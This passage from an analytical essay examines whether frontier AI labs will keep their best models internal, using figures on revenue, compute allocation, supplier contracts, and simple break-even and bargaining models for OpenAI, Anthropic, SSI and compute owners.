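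Patel also thinks the delay will lengthen, because release takes a lot of tedious work. The lab has to build filters and interfaces, set up secure access through cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that don't help its own research, such as making slide decks. The Mythos case partly supports him, since Anthropic took nine weeks to go from the restricted launch to a version with public safeguards. But later releases didn't slow down. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. Agents can do much of the tedious work and are getting better at it. The filters seem to be the exception, since they were the reason for the November pause and have to improve as fast as the models' ability to do harm.

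This step is hard to reconcile with Patel's argument elsewhere in his essay that a lab has to solve the problems of safe public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If labs did all that work first, release would add little cost. The extra cost is large only if labs use their models internally with weaker precautions, as Chan and Manning describe.

Patel also expects releases to become politically risky. Once new models clearly replace office workers, labs may fear that each release will provoke the public or the government, while expecting no objection to internal research. He accepts that, as far as the data show, AI hasn't yet automated whole white-collar jobs. The June directive shows that a release can prompt government action against a lab within days, though the issue there was foreign access, not jobs. The directive also covered Mythos 5, so limiting a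 model to selected customers didn't protect it. Secrecy is politically risky too. Mowshowitz responded to METR's redacted report by endorsing a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and incidents like the Hugging Face hack make it hard to keep unreleased models out of politics.

### Whether serving customers still pays

Patel argues that labs will earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more access to today's models. His evidence is a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which AdamYedidia (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

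As a rough estimate, if customers get less than 30% of the compute and use twice as much Claude as Anthropic does, then Anthropic's own use takes less than 15%, leaving more than 55% for training and experiments. This assumes that the letter measures use in compute. The ratio of internal to customer use has risen at least 4.5-fold, from under one-ninth to about a half. So Anthropic has found more and more internal uses for Claude, and it could use the chips that serve customers for research instead.

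That is good evidence that the cost of serving customers is rising, but much weaker evidence that the benefit is falling. A company that spends most of its compute on research may still depend on the smaller part that brings in money, just as a drug company depends on its few approved drugs. Patel's own interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel supports this objection. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) attributes the two labs' growing share of compute to their earning more from each chip, which lets them outbid everyone else. Superintelligence may be worth more than any product, but a lab has to pay its bills before it gets there, and if it stopped selling its best model, it would risk losing the advantage that gets it chips.

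A lab can ease this conflict by selling what its best model makes while keeping the model private. Mills reports that one idea under discussion is to give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup. If several labs are level, it says they should sell products, because competition will push down the price of model access. It adds that a lab with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to keep its top model and use it to build products nobody else can match yet.

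This reverses part of Patel's prediction, since it makes a long lead a reason to sell. The two disagree because they assume the lab has different goals. If it wants profit from the current generation of models, it gains most from a monopoly on the best one by selling access. If it wants to reach superintelligence first, extra revenue matters only if it buys more compute. A lab will lean toward selling while it has trouble paying for compute, and toward keeping its best model internal, as Patel predicts, once it has secured enough.

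Big Technology also gives reasons why labs may not withhold their best models. Doing so would probably destroy their income from outside developers, which would be awkward to explain to investors before a share sale. Five to seven labs may now be at or near the frontier, so customers who can't get one company's best model can go elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea of withholding models outright. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His words are weak evidence, since he has reason to reassure customers and regulators. OpenAI's release of Astra and the three Fable releases within five months are stronger evidence.

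Anthropic's November pause is the strongest evidence on the other side, because the company announced it after listing its shares on Nasdaq. Fear of disappointing investors evidently didn't prevent it. But Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A company hoarding models to win a race would be unlikely to slow its own use of them, even slightly, so the safety explanation seems more likely than a commercial one.

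The pause could still have the effect Patel predicts. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at 29 points a year, each month without a release would widen the gap by about 2.4 points. Three months would widen it by more than 7 points, which is more than Brinton's whole average. The training delay should reduce this somewhat. Competition may also shorten the pause, because customers who can't get Anthropic's newest model can buy OpenAI's. If OpenAI also holds back its best models, as its employees want, Anthropic would lose far fewer customers by waiting.

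## Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic: paying for compute with and without customers

The fifth premise of the decoupling argument is that a lab can pay for its compute without selling access to its best model. Some labs already run on investors' money and sell nothing, so this is possible on a small scale. It is much harder at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

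### Labs that sell nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in June 2024, has no product and no revenue. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news report. A second Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of $7 billion. This total excludes a July 2026 investment by the chip company Nvidia, which the press puts at $5 billion. If both figures are right, SSI has raised about $12 billion.

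SSI has spent very little of this money on staff. 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, and a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported more than 50. Co-founder Daniel Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (quoted in Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Until this year, SSI mainly used Google's AI chips. It expects the Nvidia deal to multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months, but hasn't said from what starting point.

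Outsiders can't judge what the money has produced because SSI keeps its research secret. SSI says the research has become "worth scaling", and Nvidia invested after looking at it. Globes reported in August that investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first language model within days, though much of the talk about the model was speculation.

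SSI shows that a famous founder can fund a lab for years without customers, but not that such a lab can match the leaders' spending. If OpenAI still uses about half its compute for research, as it did in 2025, SSI's $12 billion would pay for less than six months of that research compute.

Younger companies with similar plans have far less. Core Automation aims to automate its own research with a small team. Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to use AI to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million by June 2026, according to The Information. At $2 an hour per chip, that would be enough to rent about 37,000 chips for a year, or 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. These companies are betting that automated research needs good ideas much more than chips, the side of the compute dispute with the least evidence.

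### How far OpenAI's sales cover its spending

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal story based on documents for investors. They imply costs of $20.9 billion, of which revenue covered 48%.

The adjusted figure makes OpenAI's finances look better because it leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. With that included, sales covered about 43% of costs. An operating loss also isn't the same as cash spent, so these figures can't be used to work out exactly how fast OpenAI is using up its investors' money.

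OpenAI's revenue is covering a growing share of its costs. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so new revenue covered roughly four-fifths of new spending. By the end of September, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That is $12.5 billion a quarter, which would still cover only 60% of the third quarter's costs. Advertising brings in little so far, about $1 billion a year according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

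Investors cover OpenAI's losses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and won't list its shares before 2027. At the third quarter's rate, it would lose about $44 billion a year, or 3.5% of that valuation. OpenAI could therefore cover its losses by selling a small stake every year, for as long as investors think it is worth 25 times its annualised revenue. They presumably think so because sales are growing fast, and a lab that gave up its customers would have to persuade them in some other way.

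### What Anthropic's filing discloses

Anthropic's sales cover its costs, at least on an adjusted basis. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

| | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | $16.8bn |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn | about +$1.8bn |
| Implied costs | $16.8bn | $20.9bn | about $15.0bn |
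| Share of costs that sales cover | 40% | 48% | 112% |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through its partners, so the real gap is smaller than the one in the table.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates from the securities filing that Anthropic made less than 70 cents in sales per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, it had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and generated about $3.45 billion in cash after investment. Its official loss for the same six months was $80 billion, but nearly all of that came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a $42 billion loss for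 2025, of which $34 billion was also an accounting charge.

Customers have evidently paid for a large part of Anthropic's research. The company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, by Mowshowitz's count, so it has spent only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Its compute alone cost about $18 billion between the start of 2024 and June 2026. That total adds the yearly figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) to the half-year figure of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

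Tully counts seven Anthropic contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, of which the company can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives totals of up to $750 billion, depending on which leases are included. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. As of June, the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, about one-fortieth of the $441 billion it can't avoid paying.

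Anthropic concludes in the filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Mowshowitz reads the company's business plan as closing the loop of AI self-improvement. But its managers probably don't expect automated research to free them from customers soon, because they have signed contracts that only a great many customers can pay for. They may still expect to have something far more valuable to sell by the time the payments are due.

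### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research (including training) and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

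OpenAI's compute for research grew even as customers took a larger share of the total, because the total grew much faster than their share. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. Even if all of them had been used for research, the half of its fleet available for research a year later would have been more than twice as large. Customers also helped to pay for this growth.

Anthropic gives customers a smaller share of its compute. Epoch AI finds that most of Anthropic's 2025 compute went to research and training. For the first half of 2026, Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. Together these exceed the $8.945 billion compute total in EconoTimes, so if that total is right, the larger figure probably includes other research costs. If serving customers did cost $2.4 billion, it took 27%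 of the compute budget and left 73%, which fits the figure of more than 70% in the leaked Situational Awareness letter.

Anthropic may therefore have about as much compute for research as OpenAI, despite having far less in total. Seventy per cent of Anthropic's 1.19 million is about 830,000, and half of OpenAI's 1.74 million is 870,000. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates, but it shows why total compute is a poor measure of how much research a lab can do.

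Most research compute goes to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce the models a lab sells. Epoch AI found this pattern at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab can therefore move research chips to customers when sales are good, or take them back, without interrupting a large training run, and labs make this choice all the time.

### A break-even example

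Suppose an hour on a chip costs a lab $2, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, and customers pay $8 for the work a chip does in an hour. If the lab moves one chip-hour from research to customers, it loses an hour of research now and gains $8, since it pays the $2 for the chip either way. The $8 will buy four chip-hours later, perhaps in a year, when the lab can get more chips. So the lab breaks even if an hour of research now is worth four hours of research in a year.

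In general, the lab should serve customers when

*r*/*p* > *v*

where *r* is what customers pay for a chip-hour, *p* is the price of a chip-hour when the lab can next buy one, and *v* is the number of later research hours that one hour now is worth.

| Situation | Customers pay (*r*) | Later chip-hour costs (*p*) | Later hours gained per hour sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8 | $2 | 4 |
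| Competition halves the price of AI | $4 | $2 | 2 |
| A chip shortage also doubles the price of chips | $4 | $4 | 1 |
| The lab sells only an older model, at a quarter of the price | $2 | $2 | 1 |

In the last two cases, the lab should serve customers only if it would lose nothing by delaying its research a year. A lab that withholds its best model therefore has less reason to serve anyone, because the older model earns much less per chip.

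Anthropic made $16.3 billion in sales on $2.4 billion of serving costs, an average of $6.80 per dollar, compared with $4 in the starting case. The next chip would probably earn less than that average, because the customers who pay most presumably have their capacity already, and finding new ones takes salespeople and discounts.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on AI that spring, describes demand exceeding supply and AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightening their usage limits. Anthropic was turning away work while most of its compute went to research. One explanation is that it already valued an hour of compute for research more than the several hours it could buy later with revenue from customers. A more mundane one is that many of the affected users paid a flat monthly fee, so giving them an extra hour would have brought in no revenue.

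### Ways to fund a lab that withholds its best model

A lab that followed the obvious plan of selling older models would probably lose customers within months if those models were much worse than its rivals' best. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling recent models, and a modest difference in quality seems to have affected sales that quickly. OpenAI's growth recovered as demand for its recent models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to several Opus models that users disliked, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

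Falling prices are also a problem. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival could match an eight-month-old model for about 22% of the original cost (10^(−8/12)). The lab's own costs would fall too, but it couldn't charge much above them for something many companies can make. The plan works better during a chip shortage, when customers take whatever capacity they can find. In spring 2026, even four-year-old chips were becoming more expensive to rent.

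Investors are a stronger alternative to customers than they used to be. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in one share sale, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, although it was once reasonable to doubt that private investors would put more than some tens of billions of dollars into a single AI project. Together with the money it already had, the sale gave Anthropic more than $200 billion. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $15 billion, or $60 billion a year, so it could in principle operate at that level for more than three years without selling anything.

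This matters because a lab might need to do without customers only briefly. The fastest phase of automated research could be over in months, and the lab would have built or rented most of its data centres beforehand, with money it raised while it still had a public product. Over a period that short, the fifth premise looks true of Anthropic. It looks much less true over the length of Anthropic's contracts, since $200 billion is less than half of the $441 billion the company can't avoid paying. Even a short period without customers would be harder for OpenAI, which already needs investors to cover half its costs.

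Shareholders might object if a company stopped selling its main product, but at Anthropic they couldn't do much about it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Lenders are harder to ignore. Epoch AI describes how institutions finance chips for Anthropic against its promise of long-term payments, with suppliers backing part of the risk. Those institutions might lend less, or demand better terms, if the sales behind that promise disappeared.

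A lab that keeps its model secret also can't show investors growth in users and revenue, which is the evidence they usually rely on. SSI's deal with Nvidia suggests that such a lab could instead show its research in confidence to a few rich investors. This approach has raised billions of dollars, but nobody has yet tried it for hundreds of billions, and the investors who could afford that much are mostly the large technology companies that also supply the chips.

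A government could pay if it thought the project mattered to national security. Governments have funded projects of this size before, and they don't need a return within a few years. But a government that paid would almost certainly want to control who used the model and what for. This would give it a power over the lab that no single customer has when there are millions of them.

Finally, a lab could use the model itself to make money. Trading in financial markets is the natural candidate, because it requires no customers and an advantage is worth more when fewer firms share it. By a rough estimate, trading firms worldwide earn $200 billion a year from trading. To pay for $25 billion of research compute, about half of OpenAI's 2026 budget, a lab would have to capture an eighth of those earnings. This seems a lot for a newcomer, even one with a much better model, because other firms adapt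 and a strategy that works with a small sum often stops working with a large one. Trading income would still be a useful supplement for a lab of SSI's size.

Drug discovery could bring in more in the long run, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio. But clinical trials take years, however quickly an AI system designs the drug. A lab could get some of the money sooner by selling promising compounds to drug companies early, though it would give up most of the profit.

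A lab that trades or designs molecules still faces the choice in the break-even example. Chips can't do AI research while they are doing this work, so it has to earn more per chip than customers would pay. If it does, the lab can keep its model private and lose nothing. There is no public evidence yet that either business earns that much.

### Whether automation makes revenue more or less important

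Labs' spending has so far risen as they have automated more of their research. OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the figures Epoch AI uses, and its total compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Automation may not be the cause, since much of the money goes to serving customers, but there is no sign here that labs with better automated researchers need to spend less.

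In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic describes its gains in algorithmic efficiency as "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute do the work of 100. Anthropic treats each multiplier as adding to its stock of compute, and expects Claude to find more of them by itself. In theory, a lab could instead use such gains to rent fewer chips.

That is sensible if the goal is to stay ahead. When each chip does four times as much research, each dollar spent on chips also buys four times as much research, so extra revenue becomes more valuable to the lab. But the break-even point doesn't move. In the starting case, the hour of research the lab gives up and each of the four hours it can buy with the proceeds are all worth four times as much as before. Faster research therefore gives a lab no reason, by itself, to drop its customers.

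It does so only if it makes time more urgent, which raises *v*. That could happen if early improvements speed up all later ones, or if a lab thinks that whoever gets to superintelligence first will win so much that research after that hardly counts. A shortage of chips has a similar effect. If a lab has $200 billion and nobody has chips to sell, another billion from customers adds nothing to its research this year, but the chips serving those customers could add something immediately.

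Automation probably raises the need for revenue while a lab is still building up its compute, and may remove it near the end, if there is a recognisable end. A lab that misjudged that moment and stopped selling two years too early would have spent its savings and sent its customers to its rivals, who would use the revenue to buy chips. Even a lab that fully expects to automate its research therefore has good reason to keep selling until quite late.

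## Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia: whether power moves to the owners of compute

A lab that depends less on users, customers and new recruits will still need chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and some of the companies they rent from also train competing models. Compute owners could therefore gain the leverage that customers and employees lose, unless the lab can easily switch suppliers or its contracts already fix the terms.

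### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's compute at around 5 million H100 equivalents, almost 4 million of which come from TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself.

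| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Google and Amazon, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and Microsoft |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

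Epoch AI, which made these estimates, thinks DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google rents many of its chips to other companies, uses others for its own products, and doesn't disclose the split. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's total.

Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest cloud provider, held about 27% of the company when it restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later share sales have presumably reduced that stake. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the technology companies avoid taking controlling stakes only because control would attract regulators, and that they invest partly as a hedge in case their own AI work fails.

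SpaceX built two huge data centres, Colossus 1 and 2, for its own Grok models and now rents capacity at both to Anthropic. AI chips have become so scarce that Google, their largest owner, is also renting more from SpaceX, a competitor.

### Anthropic's contracts and shareholders

Anthropic's filings describe its terms with suppliers in unusual detail. The amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In September, Parekh had put Anthropic's compute commitments at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

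*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the SpaceX total. Willison (2026) quotes the notice period from SpaceX's share filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference |
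| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel after a breach, or drop capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | Under the May agreements, either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

Google is also due to supply Anthropic with more TPUs between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this out of its total. The Amazon deal covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. OpenAI's entire fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

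Google reportedly holds about 14% of Anthropic, according to The State of AI. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 and committed up to $25 billion more in April 2026. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. But these shares bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners", and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon's notes are also converting into non-voting shares.

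Google's 14% stake in Anthropic also gives it little reason to charge Anthropic less. If Google raised Anthropic's bill by $1 billion, it would lose $140 million through its stake and come out $860 million ahead.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on these companies through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips and puts them in data centres that partners run. The leases total $125.2 billion over five years. This gives Anthropic more control over how it uses the chips, but it still doesn't own them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

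Some of the leased chips belong to companies that exist only to own them. One of these, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. According to Epoch AI, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs and guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. At Lake Mariner, one of the data-centre sites, Google can take over the lease if the operator, Fluidstack, defaults. So if Anthropic ran into serious financial trouble, its suppliers could end up controlling some of the compute it was counting on.

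Anthropic could probably afford to do without Broadcom's guarantee, but finding another gigawatt of chips would be much harder. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of guaranteed debt and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, which is less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. The cost of losing the guarantee might be lower than that, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last, or higher, if few lenders would risk that much money without a guarantee.

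### How a lab and a compute owner divide the gains

The owner of a model needs chips to earn anything from it, and the owner of the chips earns much more when the chips run a good model. How the two divide the proceeds depends on what each could earn without the other.

Suppose a lab and a compute owner can create 100 together. Without a deal, the owner could earn 60 by renting its chips to somebody else, and the lab could earn 10 with whatever chips it could find. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 30. If they split that evenly, the owner gets 60 + 15 = 75 and the lab gets 10 + 15 = 25. In general, when the deal is worth *V*, the owner's alternative is *O* and the lab's is *L*, the lab gets

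(*V* − *O* + *L*)/2

and the owner gets the rest.

| Situation | Value together | Owner's alternative | Lab's alternative | Owner gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival labs are as good | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| The lab has other suppliers | 100 | 60 | 35 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| The model becomes twice as valuable, and they bargain again | 200 | 60 | 10 | 125 | 75 |
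| The model becomes twice as valuable, but an old contract fixes the rent at 75 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 125 |

When rival labs are just as good as the lab, the compute owner can earn 90 from any of them, so the lab gets no more than it could earn alone. Having other suppliers helps the lab, but raising its alternative from 10 to 35 adds only 12.5 to its share, because its share rises by half of any increase in its alternative.

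The last two rows matter most for automated research. If a lab improves its model by itself and has to negotiate a new contract, half of the gain goes to the owner of the compute. Under a long fixed-price contract, the lab keeps all of the gain but also bears the whole loss if the model is worth less than expected.

Fixed prices cover only the compute a lab has already ordered. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would total about $100 billion over the next four quarters. Anthropic has obligations of $70.7 billion due in that period, so it would have to buy the other 30% or so on whatever terms it could get.

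Anthropic currently keeps most of what customers pay for each use of Claude. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving Claude, so the owners of the chips used for serving got at most 15 cents of each dollar of sales. But Anthropic spends much of the remainder on compute for research. Compute and infrastructure took 58 cents of every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Compute owners can therefore collect more than half of a lab's revenue without much bargaining power, because the lab wants to grow. Automation probably increases this share, since it gives a lab more reason to spend on chips than on salaries.

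### Aschenbrenner's letter to investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the investment fund Situational Awareness, makes a strong version of the case for the labs in his letter to investors of 24 November 2026. The leaked figures on Anthropic's own use of Claude come from the same letter. He expects three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds a forecast that the leading labs' combined annualised revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

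The letter argues that labs will outbid Nvidia for the components of AI chips, so model makers will take most of the value. Nvidia designs chips, pays other companies to make the parts, and sells the result at a large markup. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to help design chips from 2028, which would make it easier for a lab to do without Nvidia. *巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言* (小小, 2026) lists Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies that Aschenbrenner thinks could lose most of their value.

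Suppose the parts of a chip cost $10,000, Nvidia sells the finished chip for $40,000, and a leading lab can earn $100,000 with it after other expenses. If the lab had its own chip design, it could pay almost $100,000 for the parts, while Nvidia could pay only as much as its customers would cover through the price of the finished chip. If no other lab could earn so much from a chip, the leading lab would outbid Nvidia for the parts. But if several equally good labs still needed Nvidia's chips, they would bid up the price of a finished chip, and Nvidia could match the leader's offer.

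In both cases the parts become more expensive, and the companies that make them gain. The claim that model makers will take most of the value doesn't seem to account for this. Aschenbrenner has probably thought of it, because his portfolio includes the memory makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk as well as Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner has a large financial interest in the argument. Anthropic is his fund's biggest private holding, and 新智元's *Anthropic将成全球最赚钱公司！25岁AI股神167页绝密信刷屏* (2026) reports that the holding has gained about 15-fold. He is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, and his fund has invested in Fluidstack, which provides data centres for Anthropic. The fund has suspended short selling, so it doesn't currently bet directly on a fall in Nvidia's shares. It lost 65% in the third quarter, mostly in July, but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to *After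 a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). None of this makes his argument wrong, but his record this year shows that an investment based on a forecast about AI can do very badly even when the technology keeps improving.

The revenue forecast is very ambitious. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's was about $68 billion based on its third quarter. Together they would have to grow more than eightfold in 15 months, unless other labs earned a large part of the trillion. Anthropic grew about that fast earlier in 2026, but OpenAI didn't.

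### Baker's reply

Gavin Baker, who has a financial interest as an investor in Safe Superintelligence, replied that competition among models would shift the gains to compute. He also thought that a company with its own compute and its own models could overtake OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first part of his reply is the case in the table where rival labs are as good, and there is some evidence for it. Five to seven labs may now be at or near the frontier, and customers seem to respond within months when one lab's models disappoint. The strongest evidence against it is the prices labs can still charge. If customers saw the models as interchangeable, the price of using one would fall towards the cost of the chips. But SemiAnalysis estimated in July that some API sales had a gross margin above 85%, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). So the leading labs aren't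 yet selling a commodity, though a compute shortage can also keep prices high.

Nvidia has good reason to help bring about the world Baker describes. The Diff, a business newsletter, argues that Nvidia wants to support labs other than the leader. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence and its own model, Nemotron 4, are consistent with this. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 23, 2026* (2026) puts the cost of training Nemotron 4 at $6 billion and describes it as an American answer to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. A company with chips but no lab could run such a model, so it could earn more without OpenAI or Anthropic. But Nvidia is also hedging, since it has agreed to invest in Anthropic.

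However, *‘Rabbits Out of Hats’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amazon's growing effort to sell its Trainium chips in competition with Nvidia. Labs have better alternatives when more companies sell good chips. This makes it harder for one chip designer to keep a large markup, though it doesn't end a shortage if every design needs the same scarce memory and factory time.

The power of compute owners also depends on how many buyers they have. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts this year, 50 next year and 70 in 2028, with the two labs taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so older ones soon make up little of total compute. But taking half of each year's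 new compute wouldn't give the labs more than half of the total, so their share of new chips would have to keep rising in 2028.

If Patel is right, compute owners will depend heavily on two tenants. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments already make up about 19% of the $578 billion in contracted sales that Amazon's cloud business has yet to deliver. An owner that has built so much capacity for one tenant can't easily replace that tenant, so its alternative may be much worse than 60, especially if the other large tenant already has enough chips.

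### Google as landlord and rival

Google is the best test of Baker's claim that an integrated company could overtake the labs. It has more chips than anyone else, doesn't pay Nvidia's markup on most of them, and has a frontier lab that could use them. Yet in SemiAnalysis's July ranking of AI labs, Google had fallen to fifth.

Google had agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its seventh-generation TPUs, with no clause that would let it take them back. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), one such chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. A million would equal 2.3 million H100s, more than DeepMind's 1.58 million at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis argued that the deal left Google's researchers short of compute and contributed to the departure of Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic.

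*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives a different explanation: established companies often squander their opportunities, and Google's many existing products have held it back. Engineers at DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own coding tools, a problem more chips wouldn't obviously have fixed, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.
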